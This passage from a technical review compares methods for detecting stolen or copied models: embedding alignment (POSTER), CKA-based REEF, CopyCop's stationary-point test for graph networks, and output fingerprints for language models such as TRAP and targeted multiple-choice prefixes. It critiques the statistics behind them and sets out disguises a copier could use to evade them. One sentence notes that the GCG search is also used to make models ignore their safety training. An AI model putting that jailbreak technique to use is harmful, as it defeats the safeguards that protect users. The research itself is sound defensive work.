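4. The score is the average squared distance that remains between the suspect's and the victim's embeddings.
5. The verifier also measures the distance from the aligned suspect to several reference models, and uses a t-test to check whether the suspect is significantly closer to the victim.

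Zhang and colleagues extracted surrogates from three victim models, two face encoders and an OpenAI text encoder. The face surrogates had the same architecture as their victims, and the text surrogate was a network of six fully connected layers. They then disguised the surrogates' embeddings with a random combination of rotation, scaling and translation. They tested with 5,000 inputs and three reference models, and counted a suspect as a copy if the p-value was at most 0.001.

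| Task | t without disguise | t with disguise | Distance with disguise | Distance after alignment |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| Faces (MobileNet) | 31.9 | 32.1 | 329.24 | 0.29 |
| Faces (Inception-ResNet) | 39.1 | 39.2 | 25.65 | 0.25 |
| Spam | 36.9 | 37.4 | 25.36 | 0.03 |
| Film reviews | 23.8 | 24.4 | 25.38 | 0.02 |
| News categories | 178.6 | 192.8 | 25.26 | 0.02 |
| News topics | 51.1 | 51.7 | 25.18 | 0.02 |

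Alignment restored the distances almost exactly to their values before the disguise, and t hardly changed. Rotation, scaling or translation alone also made little difference. This is strong evidence that POSTER can undo all three.

### What three reference models can show

The t-test is much less convincing. Its null hypothesis is that the suspect's average distance to the reference models equals its distance to the victim. With D for the distance to the victim, and μ and σ for the mean and standard deviation of the three reference distances, the statistic is

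t = (μ − D) / (σ / √3)

If the reference distances are 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 and D is 0.30, then t is 36 and p is 0.0008. If they are 0.40, 0.51 and 0.62, the average is the same but t is only 3.3 and p is 0.08. So a tiny p-value may mean only that the reference models are very similar. They probably were in these experiments, because the reference models for faces were versions of the victim trained with different learning rates, and those for text were the victim plus a small extra network, also trained with different learning rates.

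With three reference models, p is roughly 1/t² when t is large, so p falls to 0.001 when t is about 31.6. The film-review surrogate had a t of 23.8 without a disguise, which gives a p of about 0.0018. The paper reports this as 0.001 and counts it as a success.

The null hypothesis also concerns the average reference distance, but the owner needs to know whether a single innocent model could be this close. Testing whether D could be one more distance of the same kind would halve every t, and only the surrogate for news categories would then reach 0.001. Even that test assumes that the distances are normally distributed. Without this assumption, three reference models provide very little evidence, because a victim no different from them would still be the closest of the four to the suspect one time in four.

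POSTER also biases the comparison towards the victim, because it fits the alignment to minimise the suspect's distance to the victim and then reuses that alignment for the reference models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an owner without variants of the victim could use unrelated models as references. But an unrelated model has its own arbitrary coordinates, so the reused alignment would leave it far from any suspect, innocent or not. A fairer test would align the suspect with each reference model separately.

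None of the suspects in these experiments was independent, so POSTER's false positive rate is unknown.

### Why alignment needs many inputs

POSTER also failed when the verifier used too few inputs. Each face embedding has 128 numbers. With 100 inputs, both face surrogates were further from the victim than from the reference models, but with 200 inputs, t rose to 17 or 18. Each text embedding has 1,536 numbers. With 1,000 inputs, three of the four text surrogates had a t below 4, but with 2,000 inputs, all four had a t above 23.

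Zhang and colleagues say the results improved because more data gives greater statistical significance, but the sample size in their t-test is the number of reference models, which was always three. A more likely explanation is that the inputs now outnumbered the dimensions. Fitting a sphere to text embeddings means solving for 1,537 unknowns. With only 1,000 points, infinitely many spheres fit, and the method may pick one with the wrong radius.

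Too few inputs can also make unrelated models look alike. Random embeddings with many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, so any two small sets of them have almost the same shape, and a rotation can place one nearly on top of the other. For 100 random embeddings of length 1 with 1,536 dimensions, the best rotation reduces the average squared distance from about 2 to about 0.03, which is as close as the text surrogates were to the victim. Even with 5,000 random embeddings, the best rotation roughly halves the distance. A small distance after alignment is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the distances of independent models aligned in the same way.

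### Comparing similarities between inputs

A verifier can avoid estimating a rotation by comparing how each model's embeddings relate to one another, as SAC does with classifier outputs. For each model, the verifier subtracts the average embedding from each embedding and computes the dot product of every pair. The results form a similarity matrix with one row and one column per input.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed comparing neural networks by a measure called centred kernel alignment, or CKA. If K is the victim's similarity matrix and L the suspect's, its simplest version is

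CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

where the sums run over all entries. This is the cosine similarity between the two matrices, treated as long lists of numbers. It is 1 if one matrix is a multiple of the other, and it cannot be negative.

The table shows a victim's embeddings of three inputs and two disguised copies. The embeddings in each column already average zero.

| Input | Victim | Rotated by 90° and tripled | Expanded to three numbers and tripled |
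|--|--|--|--|
| A | (2, 0) | (0, 6) | (4, 4, 2) |
| B | (−1, 1) | (−3, −3) | (0, −3, −3) |
| C | (−1, −1) | (3, −3) | (−4, −1, 1) |

The victim's dot products are 4 for A with itself, 2 for B with itself and for C with itself, −2 for A with B and for A with C, and 0 for B with C. In both copies, they are 36, 18, −18 and 0, respectively. Rotation leaves dot products unchanged, and tripling the embeddings multiplies every dot product by 9. This factor of 9 cancels because it appears in both the numerator and denominator of the formula, so the CKA is exactly 1.

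Comparing similarity matrices also works for embeddings of different lengths, unlike GrOVe and centred cosine similarity. With three inputs, the matrix is always three by three, whether each embedding has two numbers or 2,000.

### REEF and its permutation test

*REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used CKA to test whether one language model descends from another, the victim. The researchers first trained a classifier to recognise true and false answers from the victim's internal representations, the lists of numbers that one layer passes to the next. The classifier was about 80% accurate on models derived from the victim and about 50% accurate on unrelated models, which is no better than guessing. But the classifier required representations of a fixed length with the numbers in a fixed order, so they replaced it with CKA.

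REEF gives both models 200 inputs from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly. It then computes the CKA between their representations, normally at layer 18. This requires the suspect's weights or the operator's cooperation, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it can't be used on closed models. The same formula would work with black-box access to a service that returns embeddings, but they didn't test this.

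With Llama-2-7b as the victim, CKA averaged over all pairs of layers was 0.96 for derived models and 0.24 for unrelated ones. At layer 18 alone, the averages were 0.997 and 0.22.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also disguised three models by reordering their weights and representations or multiplying them by 0.8, and compared each model with its disguised version. They included three rival scores in the comparison. PCS is the cosine similarity of the weights, ICS compares HuRef's combinations of weights, which are designed to withstand reordering, and Logits compares the models' output spaces.

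| Score | Llama-2-7b, permuted | Mistral-7b, permuted | Qwen-1.5-7b, permuted | All three, scaled |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| PCS | 0 | 0 | 0 | At least 0.998 |
| Logits | 0 | 0 | 0 | At least 0.999 |
| ICS | 0.19 | 0.98 | 0.99 | At least 0.999 |
| REEF (CKA) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Permutation reduced the PCS and Logits scores to nearly 0, but ICS failed on only one model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues nevertheless describe the rival scores as falling to nearly 0. REEF's perfect scores were certain in advance, because a permutation leaves every dot product unchanged. Rotation does too, but they did not test it. Their proof covers only scaling by a single factor, although they call the scaling "column-wise".

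### When CKA is too high

CKA can be close to 1 for completely unrelated data if there are few inputs and many dimensions. According to a formula quoted by Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, the CKA of two random sets of n embeddings with d numbers each is about

d / (d + n + 1)

For 200 inputs and 8,192 dimensions this gives 0.976. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) obtained the same value from generated data in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*. As with alignment, the score is high because random embeddings are nearly at right angles to each other. The only large entries in either similarity matrix are therefore on the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself. A corrected version of CKA that leaves out the diagonal reduced the score for the random data to 0.001.

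The correction makes less difference for real language models, whose representations are far from random. Tang and colleagues repeated REEF's test on 14 models from seven families, using 200 TruthfulQA inputs and representations from layer 18. Pairs from different families had an average CKA of 0.72 before the correction and 0.65 after it. Pairs from the same family averaged 0.84 before and 0.80 after, and the two groups' scores overlapped in both cases. In a larger test with a threshold of 0.5, uncorrected REEF flagged all 98 related pairs but also all 672 unrelated ones. Some of the similarity that remains between unrelated models after the correction presumably comes from their learning similar things independently.

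These scores for unrelated models are about three times as high as REEF's inventors found, which may be partly because Tang and colleagues tested newer models. The scores also depend on the inputs. *SELF* (2025), which proposes a rival fingerprint based only on weights, uses REEF to compare Llama-2-7b with seven unrelated models. The scores were between 0.19 and 0.24 on TruthfulQA but between 0.59 and 0.68 on film reviews. A dishonest accuser could therefore choose inputs that make an innocent model look like a copy. To prevent this, the verifier should fix the inputs in advance and measure independent models on the same ones.

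A fixed threshold of 0.5 understates REEF's performance, because its scores can all be too high and still be in roughly the right order. *Beyond QA Matching* (Zeng, Chen and Wu, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.968 for REEF at distinguishing a model's direct parent from models of other families. REEF was less reliable among close relatives, ranking the true parent first in only 15 of 22 cases. On a benchmark of 65 models, *SELF* reports an AUC of 0.878 for REEF. At a false positive rate of 1%, REEF detected 63% of the derived models.

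### Disguises that lower CKA

Uniform scaling doesn't change CKA, but uneven stretching does. Suppose an adversary multiplies the second number of each of the victim's three embeddings by 10, giving (2, 0), (−1, 10) and (−1, −10). The CKA falls from 1 to 0.34. POSTER can't undo this change either, because no rotation or uniform scaling reverses it. Customers who use the embeddings for classification would still lose little accuracy.

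Repeating the second number 100 times in every embedding has the same effect as multiplying it by ten, since both changes make its contribution to each dot product 100 times as large. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplication alone can push CKA towards zero even though the two models compute the same function.

An adversary could also add meaningless numbers to the embeddings. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives how far strong random noise can lower the CKA of two otherwise identical representations. If the original has k dimensions and the verifier uses n inputs, the score falls to about √(k/n) or less, which is 0.2 for eight dimensions and 200 inputs. If the adversary put the noise only in extra positions, a customer's classifier could learn to ignore them.

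The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an experiment in which moving the representation of a single input in one of two identical sets made the CKA between them drop almost to zero, though the classes were as easy to separate as before. This can happen because a point far from all the others has such large dot products that it dominates the similarity matrix. To exploit this, an adversary would have to move the representation of at least one input that the verifier uses. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) recommends comparing only the order of the similarities, which limits the effect of a few outliers.

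Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried to evade REEF only by fine-tuning, and the one approach that worked left the model unable to write coherent text. The disguises above need not change the model's abilities, because the adversary can apply them to the finished embeddings.

A verifier could deal with uneven stretching by using a score that stays the same when the embeddings are multiplied by any invertible matrix. An older measure, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), has this property. It compares the two models using the combinations of their numbers that are most strongly correlated. However, it also gives higher similarity scores to unrelated models. *AttnDiff* (2026), which compares language models by their attention patterns, reports an average score for unrelated models of 0.31 with CCA and 0.16 with CKA.

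Such a score is useless with few inputs. Kornblith and colleagues proved that if the inputs don't outnumber the dimensions, any score of this kind gives the same result for all models whose embeddings of those inputs are linearly independent, because some invertible matrix turns any such set of embeddings into any other. For a text encoder with 1,536 dimensions, the verifier would need well over 1,536 inputs. Even then, non-linear disguises, such as applying the exponential function to every number, could affect the score.

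## Comparing the inputs at which an embedding stops changing

Uneven stretching of embeddings can defeat both alignment and CKA. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti designed CopyCop, a fingerprint for graph neural networks, around a property that stretching doesn't affect. The verifier finds inputs where a small change barely affects the victim's embedding, then checks whether the same is true of the suspect's embedding at those inputs.

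### Why a disguise preserves stationary points

A stationary point consists of a graph, one of its nodes and a direction in which to change that node's features. In DBLP, a direction is a list of 1,639 numbers that specifies how far to raise or lower each of a publication's features. The point is stationary if a small nudge in that direction leaves the node's embedding unchanged to first order, meaning that the change in the embedding shrinks faster than the nudge does.

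Suppose a model has one input x and one output, h(x) = (x − 3)² + 1, and an adversary disguises a copy by applying the exponential function to the output. The only stationary point is x = 3. The table shows how the outputs change when x increases by 0.01 from this point and from an ordinary point.

| Input | Change in h | Change in the disguised output |
|--|--|--|
| x = 3 | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| x = 4 | 0.0201 | 0.1500 |

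The disguise changes every output, but x = 3 is still stationary. The chain rule explains why. If φ is the disguise, the slope of the disguised output is

φ′(h(x)) × h′(x)

When h′(x) is zero, the product is also zero. If φ′ is never zero, the product is zero only when h′(x) is zero, so the disguise creates no new stationary points. The disguise φ(h) = (h − 2)² doesn't meet this condition because its slope is zero at h = 2, so the disguised copy gains stationary points at x = 2 and x = 4.

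The same proof works for real embeddings. Let v be the rate at which the embedding changes as the input moves in direction w, and let J be the matrix of φ's partial derivatives. The disguised embedding then changes at the rate Jv, which is zero whenever v is zero. The converse requires φ to be locally invertible, meaning that Jv is zero only when v is zero.

The test relies only on the first half of this proof, which does not require φ to be invertible. For example, deleting half the numbers in every embedding loses information but leaves the victim's stationary points stationary. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti tested longer embeddings but not shorter ones, so CopyCop may work against more disguises than they tried.

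### How CopyCop tests a suspect

Most graph networks have many stationary points. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) show in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* that if a network turns D features into an embedding of d numbers, every input has at least D − d independent directions that leave the embedding unchanged to first order. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti's tests on DBLP used eight numbers per embedding, which gives at least 1,631 such directions. The result doesn't guarantee any such directions for three of their 14 datasets, which have only two or three features per node.

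CopyCop chooses the direction first and then looks for a graph on which it is stationary:

1. The verifier draws a realistic graph with features X₀ and picks a node and a direction w at random.
2. The verifier searches for features X that minimise ‖v‖ / ‖h‖ + λ‖X − X₀‖ / ‖X₀‖, where h is the victim's embedding of the node and v is its rate of change in direction w. The first term is zero at a stationary point, and the second keeps the graph realistic.
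3. The verifier repeats this to collect T stationary points, and also draws T random points without any search.
4. For each point, the verifier sends the suspect the graph, then the same graph with the node's features moved a distance δ in direction w.
5. The verifier computes the relative change in the suspect's embedding of that node, q = ‖h_after − h_before‖ / ‖h_before‖.
6. The score β is the average q at the stationary points divided by the average q at the random points. If β is at or below a threshold, the suspect counts as a surrogate.

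Suppose nudging the input changes a suspect's embeddings by 10% on average at random points. If the average change is 1% at the victim's stationary points, β is 0.1 and the suspect is probably a copy. If it is 9%, β is 0.9 and the suspect is probably independent.

Since q compares the suspect's embeddings only with each other, the verifier does not need to align the two models' embeddings, which can have different lengths. Rotating the embeddings, multiplying them all by one factor or padding them with zeros does not change q. Detection stopped improving at 20 to 40 stationary points. With 40 stationary and 40 random points, the verifier sends the suspect 160 queries.

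When features must be whole numbers, CopyCop changes a single feature by 1, which is larger than the small change the theory assumes.

In the experiments, Nandakumar and Chakrabarti replaced β with a percentile score. For each stationary point, they calculated the percentage of random points with a smaller q, then averaged these percentages. A surrogate should score close to 0, while an independent model should score about 50 if its q values at the victim's stationary points are similar to those at random points. The percentile score avoids dividing by an average that may be very small, but the mathematical guarantees are for β.

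### What the guarantee covers

The simplest guarantee assumes that the surrogate imitates the victim perfectly before any disguise, and that the verifier can tell exactly whether a point is stationary. All the victim's stationary points are then stationary for the surrogate too, so the test never misses a copy and can err only by accusing an independent model. If at least a share g of the victim's stationary points are not stationary for any given independent model, the test is correct with a probability of at least

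1 − exp(−2Tg²)

With g = 0.3 and T = 40, the exponent is −7.2 and the probability is above 99.9%. The proof supports a stronger result. The probability that an independent model is stationary at a randomly chosen point is at most 0.7, so the probability that it is stationary at all 40 is at most 0.7⁴⁰, or about 6 in 10 million.

But if g were only 0.05, the same calculation would allow a 13% chance of a false accusation, and the true value of g depends on how independent models behave.

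An imperfect surrogate can closely match the victim's outputs and still have the wrong slope. If the victim computes h(x) and the surrogate computes h(x) + 0.01 sin(100x), their outputs never differ by more than 0.01, but their slopes can differ by 1. CopyCop therefore uses a nudge of finite size. Across a nudge of 0.1, the sine term changes the output by at most 0.02. The nudge has to be large compared with the imitation error ε, but small enough that the curvature of the victim's function has little effect.

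For a surrogate, Nandakumar and Chakrabarti prove that β is at most a constant times

(C/c)² × max(ε/δ, δ)

where C/c measures how unevenly the disguise stretches distances. For an independent model, β is at least about g, so they set the threshold at g/2. Training independent models on the victim's data and measuring β for each gives only an upper limit for g. If these models all score about 0.9, the threshold could be as high as 0.45, and the test would then wrongly flag an unusual independent model that scored 0.4.

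### Detection after extraction

Nandakumar and Chakrabarti tested CopyCop on the same 14 datasets and five architectures as PreGIP. They used each trained network in turn as the victim, extracted surrogates from it, and treated the other networks trained on that dataset as independent. They did not disguise any embeddings in this test.

| Victim's architecture | Average AUC | Lowest AUC on any dataset |
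|--|--|--|
| GCN | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MixHop | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| GIN | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| ARMA | 0.89 | 0.67 |

CopyCop did better on average than the watermark PreGIP for every architecture. It separated surrogates from independent models perfectly in 51 of the 70 combinations of dataset and architecture. Its AUC was 0.64 for GIN on Amazon and for GraphSAGE on DBLP and HIV (a set of molecules). In these three cases, the independent model looked more like a copy than the surrogate did in more than a third of pairs.

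The individual AUCs are less precise than they look. Every AUC below 1 matches a multiple of 1/14 (0.64 is 9/14) or, for ARMA, 1/18 (0.94 is 17/18). This suggests that each AUC comes from only 14 or 18 pairs of a surrogate and an independent model, so ranking one pair differently would change it by 6 or 7 points. The averages over 14 datasets are more reliable, but there are too few independent models per victim to tell whether the false positive rate is, say, 1% or 5%.

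Poor imitation may explain some of the failures. In *GraphIP-Bench*, Zhao, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how often extracted graph networks (surrogates) give the same label as their victims. The strongest attacks exceeded 90% agreement on most of ten graphs, but agreement could depend heavily on the surrogate's architecture. On the RomanEmpire graph, GraphSAGE surrogates of a GraphSAGE victim agreed with it on 92% of nodes, while GCN surrogates agreed on only 39%. Such a GCN surrogate can hardly be as close an imitation as the theory requires.

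CopyCop's surrogates may have imitated the victim more closely, since they learned from embeddings, which contain more information than labels. But Nandakumar and Chakrabarti do not report the surrogates' imitation errors, so independent models that share the victim's stationary points could also explain the low AUCs.

### Detection after a disguise

The transformation test used earlier to assess GrOVe also covered CopyCop. The table shows what share of CopyCop's comparisons between a surrogate and an independent model changed.

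| Transformation of the surrogate | GCN | GIN | GraphSAGE | ARMA | MixHop |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| Permute, rotate, or rotate and scale by 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Expand to five times as many dimensions, rotate and scale by 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Multiply by a random matrix | 1% | 1% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| The same, then scale each number by a random factor from 1 to 10 | 2% | 1% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
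| Add up to 10 to each number | 9% | 3% | 20% | 26% | 22% |
| Apply the sigmoid function to each number | 7% | 2% | 14% | 21% | 12% |
| Raise each number to the fifth power | 7% | 5% | 21% | 21% | 16% |
| Apply the exponential function to each number | 13% | 9% | 20% | 40% | 26% |

The zeros were guaranteed because these transformations do not change q. The results for random matrices are more informative because such matrices stretch some directions more than others. The theory allows β to increase with the square of C/c, but in practice at most 3% of comparisons changed.

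Exponentials distort distances far more. For numbers between −3 and 3, the slope of the exponential function varies by a factor of about 400, whose square, about 160,000, makes the bound on β useless. Yet most comparisons did not change, which suggests that the bound is much too pessimistic. Stationary points remain stationary under an exponential, but the verifier measures how an imperfect copy responds to finite nudges, and the exponential can greatly enlarge some small changes.

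Translation has a surprisingly large effect, even though adding the same vector to every embedding doesn't change the difference between any two. This happens because q divides by the embedding's length. Adding 10 to every number makes short and long embeddings similar in length, which can reorder the q values. A verifier could subtract the suspect's average embedding first, or drop the division, since uniform scaling would still cancel in β. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti tested neither change.

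Their headline averages favour CopyCop over GrOVe by a wide margin, partly because they count GrOVe as 100% wrong on the three transformations that change the number of dimensions. Leaving those three out gives a much closer result:

| Average share of comparisons that changed | GCN | GIN | GraphSAGE | ARMA | MixHop |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| CopyCop, all 20 transformations | 4% | 1% | 7% | 10% | 6% |
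| GrOVe, all 20 transformations | 15% | 22% | 25% | 26% | 16% |
| CopyCop, the 17 that keep the dimension | 5% | 2% | 9% | 12% | 8% |
| GrOVe, the 17 that keep the dimension | 1% | 8% | 12% | 13% | 2% |

On these 17 transformations, GrOVe is less affected than CopyCop for GCN and MixHop and more affected for the other three architectures. Both methods average 7.1% across all five.

However, an average over a list of transformations is a poor guide to security, because an adversary can choose the one that works best. Multiplying an embedding by a matrix and rescaling each number does little or no harm to a customer's linear classifier, but it changed up to 53% of GrOVe's comparisons and no more than 3% of CopyCop's. It is also reasonable to count the changes of dimension against GrOVe, but not to average them in as if they were measured error rates. Among the disguises that do little harm,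 CopyCop is weakest against translation, which a verifier can probably correct.

The extraction results cover CopyCop and PreGIP but not GrOVe, so they don't show whether CopyCop or GrOVe is the more accurate fingerprint when there is no disguise.

### Whether independent models share stationary points

CopyCop can clear an independent model only if enough of the victim's stationary points are not stationary for that model. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti argue that independently trained networks reach different solutions and so have different stationary points. The percentile scores support this argument. Across all datasets and architectures, independent models most often scored around 50, as they would if the victim's stationary points were ordinary points for them.

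Research on image networks also supports the assumption. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) reports that two networks that differ only in their random starting weights share far fewer invariances (changes to the input that a model ignores) than their CKA suggests. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) describes earlier experiments with artificial inputs that one network treats as equivalent to a real input. Other networks often could not recognise these inputs, especially when they were made by matching the first network's later layers. Inputs made with adversarially trained networks were much easier for other networks to recognise, so adversarially trained networks may share more invariances.

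The evidence from graph networks is less favourable. Xu and colleagues replaced the node features of real graphs with artificial ones that produced nearly the same activations in a trained network's first layer. On the citation graph Cora, the new features had a cosine similarity of only 0.11 with the originals, but a GCN gave 96% of the nodes the same label as before. They then used each of six architectures to make artificial features for another citation graph, PubMed, and trained every architecture on them. Accuracy on the real test data was at most 4.6 points lower than after normal training. The features that one architecture ignores therefore seem to be mostly unnecessary for the others too.

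This doesn't refute CopyCop's assumption, since two networks can do without the same information and still respond differently to a small change in the input. But it suggests that g is well below 1 in some cases. For example, if a keyword is irrelevant to the task, every good model may learn to ignore it. Random directions that mix hundreds of features reduce this problem, but CopyCop changes one feature at a time when features are whole numbers.

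### Noise as a defence for the copier

An adversary could also add random noise to a surrogate's embeddings. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti consider this a poor defence because noise makes the embeddings less useful and the adversary doesn't know how much would avoid detection. They also cite CopyCop's robustness to pruning and fine-tuning, which they treat as sources of noise. But a pruned or fine-tuned model still returns the same embedding whenever it receives the same query. Fresh noise in every embedding is a different problem, because CopyCop measures small differences between embeddings.

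Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, calculate how noise affects such differences in text embeddings. If each of an embedding's 768 numbers has noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the noise in the embedding has a typical length of 0.28. The noise in the difference between two embeddings has a typical length of 0.39, because subtraction doubles the variance.

Suppose the embeddings have length 1 and, without noise, a nudge changes a surrogate's embedding by 0.05 at random points and by 0.005 at the victim's stationary points, so β is 0.1. With this noise, the measured changes are about 0.395 and 0.392, so β is 0.99 and the surrogate looks independent. In embeddings of eight numbers, like most of those in CopyCop's tests, the same noise would raise β only to about 0.63.

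*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) found that this amount of noise reduced retrieval performance by only about 2%. According to *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025), ten times as much would make the embeddings useless for retrieval, so the adversary has to choose the level with some care. Zhao and colleagues added noise to the category scores of a graph network classifier on Cora. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 lowered accuracy by less than 1 point, and a standard deviation of 0.5 lowered it by about 6 points.

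The adversary can also estimate how much noise is enough. A good surrogate has roughly the same stationary points as the victim, so the adversary can find some on the surrogate, run CopyCop with them, and add noise until the percentile score is near 50, the usual score for independent models. So neither of Nandakumar and Chakrabarti's reasons rules out noise as a defence, and they did not test CopyCop against noisy outputs.

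A verifier can reduce fresh noise by repeating each query and averaging the answers. In the 768-number example, reducing the noise in a difference from 0.39 to 0.01 would take about 1,500 repeats of each query. For 160 queries, that is roughly 240,000 in total, which is expensive and easy to notice. Averaging repeated answers fails if the adversary derives the noise from the query, so that the same graph always gets the same noise but a slightly altered graph gets different noise. The verifier would then have to average over many slightly different versions of each graph.

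Rounding is a milder disguise. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that storing each number in 8 bits left retrieval performance almost unchanged on five datasets. Rounding can completely hide the effect of a very small nudge, but a verifier can use a larger one, as long as it is still small enough not to noticeably change the embedding at the victim's stationary points.

The pairs of queries could reveal the test. The verifier sends two versions of each graph that differ slightly at one node, so anyone who compares them can see which node changed and how. This weakens Nandakumar and Chakrabarti's argument that an adversary can't recognise the queries, because the graphs look realistic and the chosen node and direction are secret. An operator who kept a log could look for near-duplicates and add noise only to those answers, leaving ordinary customers unaffected. The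 verifier could make this harder by sending the two versions from different accounts at different times.

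## Fingerprints in the output of language models

Chat services return text, so a verifier has no embeddings to align and no small changes to measure. To produce each token of that text, a language model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, converts the logits into probabilities and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. Most users see only the drawn tokens, not the logits or probabilities.

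Because of the random draw, a model can answer the same question differently each time. If the most likely token has a probability of 90% at every step, the model picks it 20 times in a row only about 12% of the time. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. Yang and colleagues found that several fingerprints became less reliable as the temperature rose. They consider the problem worst for reasoning models, because small random differences can grow over a long chain of thought.

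A deployer can also change a model's answers without modifying its weights, for example with a system prompt that tells the model to be brief or to play a character. Text is also made of discrete tokens, so a verifier can't adjust a prompt by tiny amounts the way it can slightly brighten an image. The gradual searches that find good queries for image classifiers therefore don't work directly on prompts.

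### Prompts that draw a fixed answer from one model

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a search method also used to make models ignore their safety training, gets round this. It uses the model's gradients to shortlist replacements for the tokens in a prompt, tests them, keeps the best and repeats. TRAP, a fingerprint from 2024, uses GCG to find a suffix that makes the victim answer with a secret number, such as 314. If a suspect also replies "314" whenever the suffix is present, it is probably the victim. The owner can pick the number at random, as with a watermark, but can't calculate the false positive rate in the same way, because a suffix fitted to that number may push other models towards it too.

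ProFLingo, also from 2024, uses prompts that draw set replies from the victim and checks whether the suspect gives the same replies. Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, criticise both methods. TRAP's suffixes are designed to work on one exact model, so they often fail on modified copies. ProFLingo compares wording, which a paraphrase or a change of format can alter. Their own method asks for a single letter:

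1. The owner takes a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a benchmark covering many academic subjects, and records which of the answers A to D the victim picks.
2. The owner chooses as the target the answer that the victim considers least likely.
3. A GCG search finds a prefix that makes the victim pick the target instead.
4. The owner collects 20 such prompts and counts how often the suspect picks the target.

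A good prompt makes the target unlikely without the prefix and likely with it. If q is the target's probability, its log-odds are log(q / (1 − q)), which are positive when q is above one half. The prompt's margin is the smaller of two numbers, the log-odds with the prefix and the negative of the log-odds without it. If the prefix raises q from 2% to 95%, these numbers are 2.9 and 3.9, so the margin is 2.9. A higher margin helps the fingerprint survive changes to the model, but very strong prefixes also pushed independent models towards the target. The search therefore stops as soon as the margin is high enough. IPGuard's margin for image classifiers involves the same trade-off.

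Wu and colleagues tested the method on four open models, each with 9 to 16 derived models and 8 to 11 independent ones. The AUC was 1.00 for three of the four original models and 0.94 for the base version of Llama 3 8B. It averaged 0.99, compared with 0.79 for TRAP, 0.89 for ProFLingo and 0.91 for ZeroPrint, which measures how a model's answers shift when the prompt changes slightly. Preparing 20 prompts for the smallest of the original models takes about seven hours.

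The gap between derivatives and independent models was sometimes narrow. Llama 3 8B gave only 65% of its target answers, while its derivatives averaged 45% and independent models 29%. On 20 questions, that is about nine target answers for a derivative and six for an independent model. Such a count typically varies by about two by chance.

Scores also depend on how a service runs the model. When Wu and colleagues queried the chat version of Llama 3 8B through the commercial service OpenRouter, it gave only 29% of the target answers. It still ranked above the three independent models in this test, which gave at most 12%. But a threshold set halfway between the laboratory scores of the derivatives and the independent models would have missed it, even though it was unmodified.

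### Comparing distributions of answers

A verifier can collect many answers from two services and test whether they come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed this method, called model equality testing (MET), for checking which model a service is really running. The test statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, is the average similarity between two answers from the first service, plus the same average for the second, minus twice the average similarity between an answer from one and an answer from the other.

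Suppose two services each name a colour, and two answers have a similarity of 1 if they are identical and 0 otherwise. The first service answers "blue" 70% of the time and "green" 30%, and the second answers "blue" 40% and "green" 60%. Two answers from the first service match with probability 0.58, two from the second with probability 0.52, and one from each with probability 0.46. The statistic is 0.58 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.46 = 0.18, whereas identical distributions would give zero. To judge whether a measured value could be due to chance, the verifier can mix the two sets of answers, split them at random many times and count how often the statistic is at least as large.

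This test copes well with sampling, but an owner usually wants to know more than whether two models have the same distribution of answers. A fine-tuned copy's distribution differs from the victim's, so the test should treat it as a different model. Yang and colleagues' results fit this. For five of the six victims they used, MET's AUC was almost exactly halfway between its detection rate and 1, which is what happens when a test gives some copies a high score and gives the other copies and all independent models the same low score.

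Yang and colleagues' own method, TOPF, works even when the suspect returns only text. The owner has the victim's weights and can compute the probability the victim assigns to each token of the suspect's answer. A high probability is weak evidence by itself, because any good model would assign a high probability to "Paris" after "The capital of France is". TOPF therefore computes the same probabilities under three public reference models. If the victim gives the suspect's tokens an average probability of 60% and the reference models give them 20%, the suspect probably descends from the victim.

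TOPF uses the whole sequence of probabilities, not just the average. A small neural network, trained on text from the victim and the reference models, turns these sequences into embeddings. The score is high if the suspect's embedding, averaged over 20 answers, is close to the victim's and further from the reference models'.

The table shows the share of copies that each method detected at a false positive rate of 3%. The copies included models with new system prompts or access to documents, as well as fine-tuned, merged and quantised models. LLMmap classifies answers to specially written prompts. TRAP has no results for the reasoning models because its search for suffixes failed on them.

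| Victim | MET | LLMmap | TRAP | TOPF |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 33% | 76% | – | 93% |
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 35% | 39% | – | 89% |
| GPT-OSS-20B (reasoning) | 37% | 51% | – | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43% | 41% | 74% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 43% | 51% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 39% | 41% | 69% | 87% |

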